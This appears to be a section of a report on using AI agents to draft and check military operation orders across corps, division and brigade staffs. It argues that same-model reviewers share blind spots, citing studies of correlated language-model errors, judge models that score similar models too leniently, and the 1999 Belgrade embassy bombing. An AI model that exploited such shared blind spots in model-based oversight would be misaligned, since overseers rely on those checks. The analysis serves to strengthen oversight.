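Agents that run on the same model at several headquarters will tend to accept the same assumptions. If an agent at corps takes 30 kilometers an hour as a normal speed for trucks at night, it will write 04:00 into the corps order, and the same model at the first division will probably not flag it. If the second division, the one staff that could have exposed the error, calculates its march with that model instead of its own march tables, it will also get 04:00 and so confirm the error. The second division's figure is a common-cause error, since correcting the corps order would not change it.

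A shared database has a similar effect even when the models differ. Suppose the terrain data list a bridge as able to carry 70 tons when it can carry 40. Three careful staffs using three different models will all plan to send tanks across.

Staffs also share prompts and templates. The corps's checklist might require staff to check that the times in an order agree with one another, but not that the march speed is realistic. If every headquarters copies that checklist, none will check the speed. Ghanem notes that faults in prompts and tool settings recur in every role that uses them.

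A brigade may check the division's summary of the corps order instead of the order itself. The brigade's agent can find contradictions in the summary but not what the summary left out. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of ways to check the reasoning of language models, traces every failure it catalogued to the checker's input rather than its judgment. One checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

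### The branching sum with errors that nobody can see

In the extreme case, every headquarters misses the same half of all errors and catches the other half. The average survival rate is still 0.5, but an error that gets past the divisions is certain to get past every other headquarters.

| Expected number of affected plans | Divisions (of 3) | Brigades (of 9) | Battalions (of 27) | All (of 39) |
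|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Every headquarters misses the same half | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 |

The first column is the same in both rows, so a corps that counted only the errors its divisions missed could not tell the two cases apart.

Real staffs probably lie somewhere in between. If some errors are invisible to everyone, and each headquarters catches enough of the others to keep the average survival rate at 0.5, the totals are:

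| Share of errors invisible to every headquarters | Expected number of affected plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1 |
| 10% | 8.8 |
| 20% | 10.9 |
| 30% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 19.5 |

Even at 10%, the invisible errors make up more than half of the corps errors that reach the battalions.

Dependence between checks matters most where the checks appear to work well. At an average survival rate of 0.2, going from independent checks to complete dependence raises the expected total from 1.2 to 7.8. At a rate of 0.9, it raises the total from 29.7 to 35.1.

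Correction is also weaker if all three divisions see and miss the same things. Together they then catch no more than one division would, and the chance of a full correction falls from 64% to 33%.

An ordinary exercise would not show whether division and brigade staffs tend to miss the same errors, because the brigade never sees the errors that the division removed. Researchers would have to give both staffs the same flawed draft to check separately. If each staff misses 50 of 100 planted errors and their checks are independent, about 25 errors should get past both. If 45 get past both, the ratio of actual to expected shared misses is 1.8. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for models that check other models' code, in which 1 means the checks are independent.

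### When two models are wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities.

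Two models' wrong answers can match more often than random choice would predict because almost all models tend to make some of the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair's wrong answers match with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to a corps, because if every model tends to give 04:00 by mistake, comparing their answers will not expose the error.

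A model that shares other models' mistakes also scores them too high. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this leniency more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to those of each model it judged, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would show. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After accounting for accuracy, the correlations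 between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They do not know why, and harder questions explain little of the trend. The finding is a correlation. It also comes from multiple-choice tests, so it's uncertain how far it holds for long documents.

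### Newer models share more of their errors

In 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much stronger models as judges of which of two answers was better. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. With a correlation of 0.21, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Four other groups judged the same 400 pairs of answers:

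| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Correlation like this would weaken a check of orders. Suppose two agents each miss 8% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.64% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 4.8% get past both, and the second agent catches only about 40% of what the first one missed.

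Correlations between pairs of headquarters still do not show how often all of them miss the same error. Suppose each of three divisions misses half of all errors, and any two of them look independent. If all three are fully independent, they all miss one error in eight. But suppose each error is missed either by all three divisions or by only the first, only the second or only the third, and these four outcomes are equally likely. Then all three miss one error in four, though every pair still looks independent. An army would have to count the errors that all its headquarters miss.

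*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these cases may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic grading. Still, this is the closest published parallel to errors that no headquarters can detect.

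Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they judge something uncertain, as in a staff's estimate of what the enemy will do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Earlier work typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Confidence may not help identify shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026), an exploratory comparison on 46 questions, GPT and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

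None of these studies used operation orders, but they suggest that buying models from several companies gives much less independence than one would expect from the number of companies.

### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed people inside. CIA director George Tenet gave a House committee the official explanation that July, in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav army's procurement directorate, about 300 meters away. The directorate was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

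An intelligence officer had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates. He estimated them from maps using a land navigation method that gives only an approximate location, and he chose the wrong building. Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the proposed target, and nobody asked how he had located it. The papers sent forward contained no warning that the location was uncertain, and reviewers at the U.S. European Command and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed it was accurate.

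The reviewers checked databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave its old address, about four miles away. Another check compared the target's coordinates with coordinates that an analyst had entered into a database for the same target. Tenet called this process "circular" and said it left the reviewers open to a "single point of data base failure".

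Five independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of finding the mistake, would all have missed it only about 3% of the time. The actual reviews were far from independent, because they all accepted the same location and relied on databases with the same fault. More reviews of that kind would probably have approved the target too.

Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer nearly stopped the attack because he remembered seeing information years earlier that put the directorate a block away from the chosen building. He had no part in the targeting and learned of the proposal by chance. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples about the discrepancy, but left for training before he could pass on further evidence. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft was on its way. He found the error because his information came from outside the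 chain of reviews.

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told the same committee that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had stated the method, and he suggested that future files describe it (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999). He also said that the procedures usually worked, since this was the only such case among more than 900 targets. Both men were explaining failures of their own organizations, although the committee's staff examined the original documents and conducted their own interviews.

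The case concerns air targeting and involved no language model. It also combined two faults, a wrong location and an outdated database. A corps order that passes through three staffs could fail in the same way if all three check a crossing site against the same outdated terrain file.

### Using a different model at each echelon

A corps could reduce shared blind spots by running a different developer's model at each level of headquarters. In the most relevant test, reported in *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, 30 pieces in all. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

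The gain may come from the second model being better at finding errors, not from it being a different model, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better on its own than the same-model reviewer. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors. Song worked alone, the study was not peer reviewed, and the raw output of the same-model reviews is missing.

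Brigades may have to run small models on their own computers when the network fails. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of small and large models were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so a small model might catch errors that a second large one would miss. But if the small model is wrong about a third of the time, as theirs were, then in a 200-item order with two errors it would wrongly dispute about 67 of the 198 correct items.

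Suppose, for example, that using one model at every echelon gives an average survival rate of 0.5, with 20% of errors invisible to everyone. The expected total is 10.9 plans. Using different models cuts the invisible share to 10%, but the weaker ones raise the average survival rate to 0.6, so the total rises to 12.1. With these figures, using different models lowers the total only if the average survival rate stays below about 0.57.

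The army would also have to secure, host and test several models, and its staffs would have to learn how each one behaves. The models could still all take the same wrong bridge rating from a shared database.

### Recomputing from the source

A division that recalculates a march time from its own vehicle speeds does not have to rely on the corps's speed figure or model. An ordinary program that divides distance by speed will do the arithmetic more reliably than a language model. Ghanem argues that such fixed methods, for the kinds of fault they cover, do not share a language model's blind spots.

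The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined give some support for this. Using a language model to assess records of the runs, they judged that most of the errors could have been addressed by controls such as having independent judges read the unused evidence and having agents recheck their beliefs against the outside world, but nobody then tried the controls.

Recomputing all 200 items in an order would take ten hours at three minutes each, but a staff could recompute the 20 that most of its plan depends on in one hour. Recomputing also requires access to the source, which the corps may hold on a network that the brigade can't reach. The check still isn't independent if both headquarters use the same wrong source. In Belgrade, a second officer who used the same maps and method might well have picked the same building.

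Recomputing what is in the corps order also won't reveal what it omits, such as a boundary. *Grading the Graders* points out that most common checks can confirm the answers a model proposed but can't prove that it left none out.

### Naming the people who check

In the Modern War Institute article, the captains at Fort Polk recommend named validators. One officer might be responsible for checking march tables and another for checking control measures. This makes it harder for each reviewer to assume that somebody else has checked, which is what the reviewers of the Belgrade target assumed.

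Ghanem warns that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, so putting an officer's name on a check does not by itself make it independent. An officer who sees that an agent has marked a march table "checked" may look only for typing errors. He should write down his own estimate of the arrival time before he opens the draft. Similarly, a corps can ask a division for its march speed before sharing the plan.

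The choice of validator matters too. Army engineers should check bridges, and someone who has driven the road should check march times. If a single corps officer validates the march tables for all three divisions, his mistakes will affect all three. He may also become a bottleneck, because the thirteen headquarters in the earlier example write 52 documents in one planning cycle, and most arrive when staffs are busiest. If he has two hours for work that needs six, he will skip most of it or delay the orders.

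### One authoritative version

The captains also recommend keeping a single authoritative version of each product, which prevents mismatches between plans. If all three divisions take the crossing time from one shared entry and keep no copies of their own, they can't disagree about it.

But if the entry is wrong, every plan has the same error, and no disagreement between neighbors exposes it. The effect on correction depends on how the divisions check. Suppose again that each of the five steps to a full correction has a probability of 0.8, except that a revision to the shared entry now reaches everyone at once:

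| | Chance of full correction |
|---|---|
| Separate copies, independent checks | 64% |
| One version, independent checks | 79% |
| One version, every division sees and misses the same things | 41% |

The last two figures are somewhat too favorable, because changing the shared entry does not recalculate the times that staffs have already derived from it. A single version helps staffs correct errors only if the divisions keep checking it against something else. If a staff deletes its own march tables because the corps maintains an official one, it loses that advantage.

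A corps can avoid much of this problem by treating decisions and facts differently. The commander decides where the boundary between two divisions runs, so every staff should take it from one source. The weight a bridge can carry is a fact that the corps may have recorded wrongly, so the authoritative entry should show the value to plan with, where it came from, and any different value that a subordinate has measured.

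Keeping those other values creates extra work, because someone at the corps has to resolve each conflict. If the corps's database lists a bridge's load limit as 70 tons and the division's engineers report 40, that person may have to send a team back to the bridge. Until the conflict is resolved, both divisions should plan on 40 tons.
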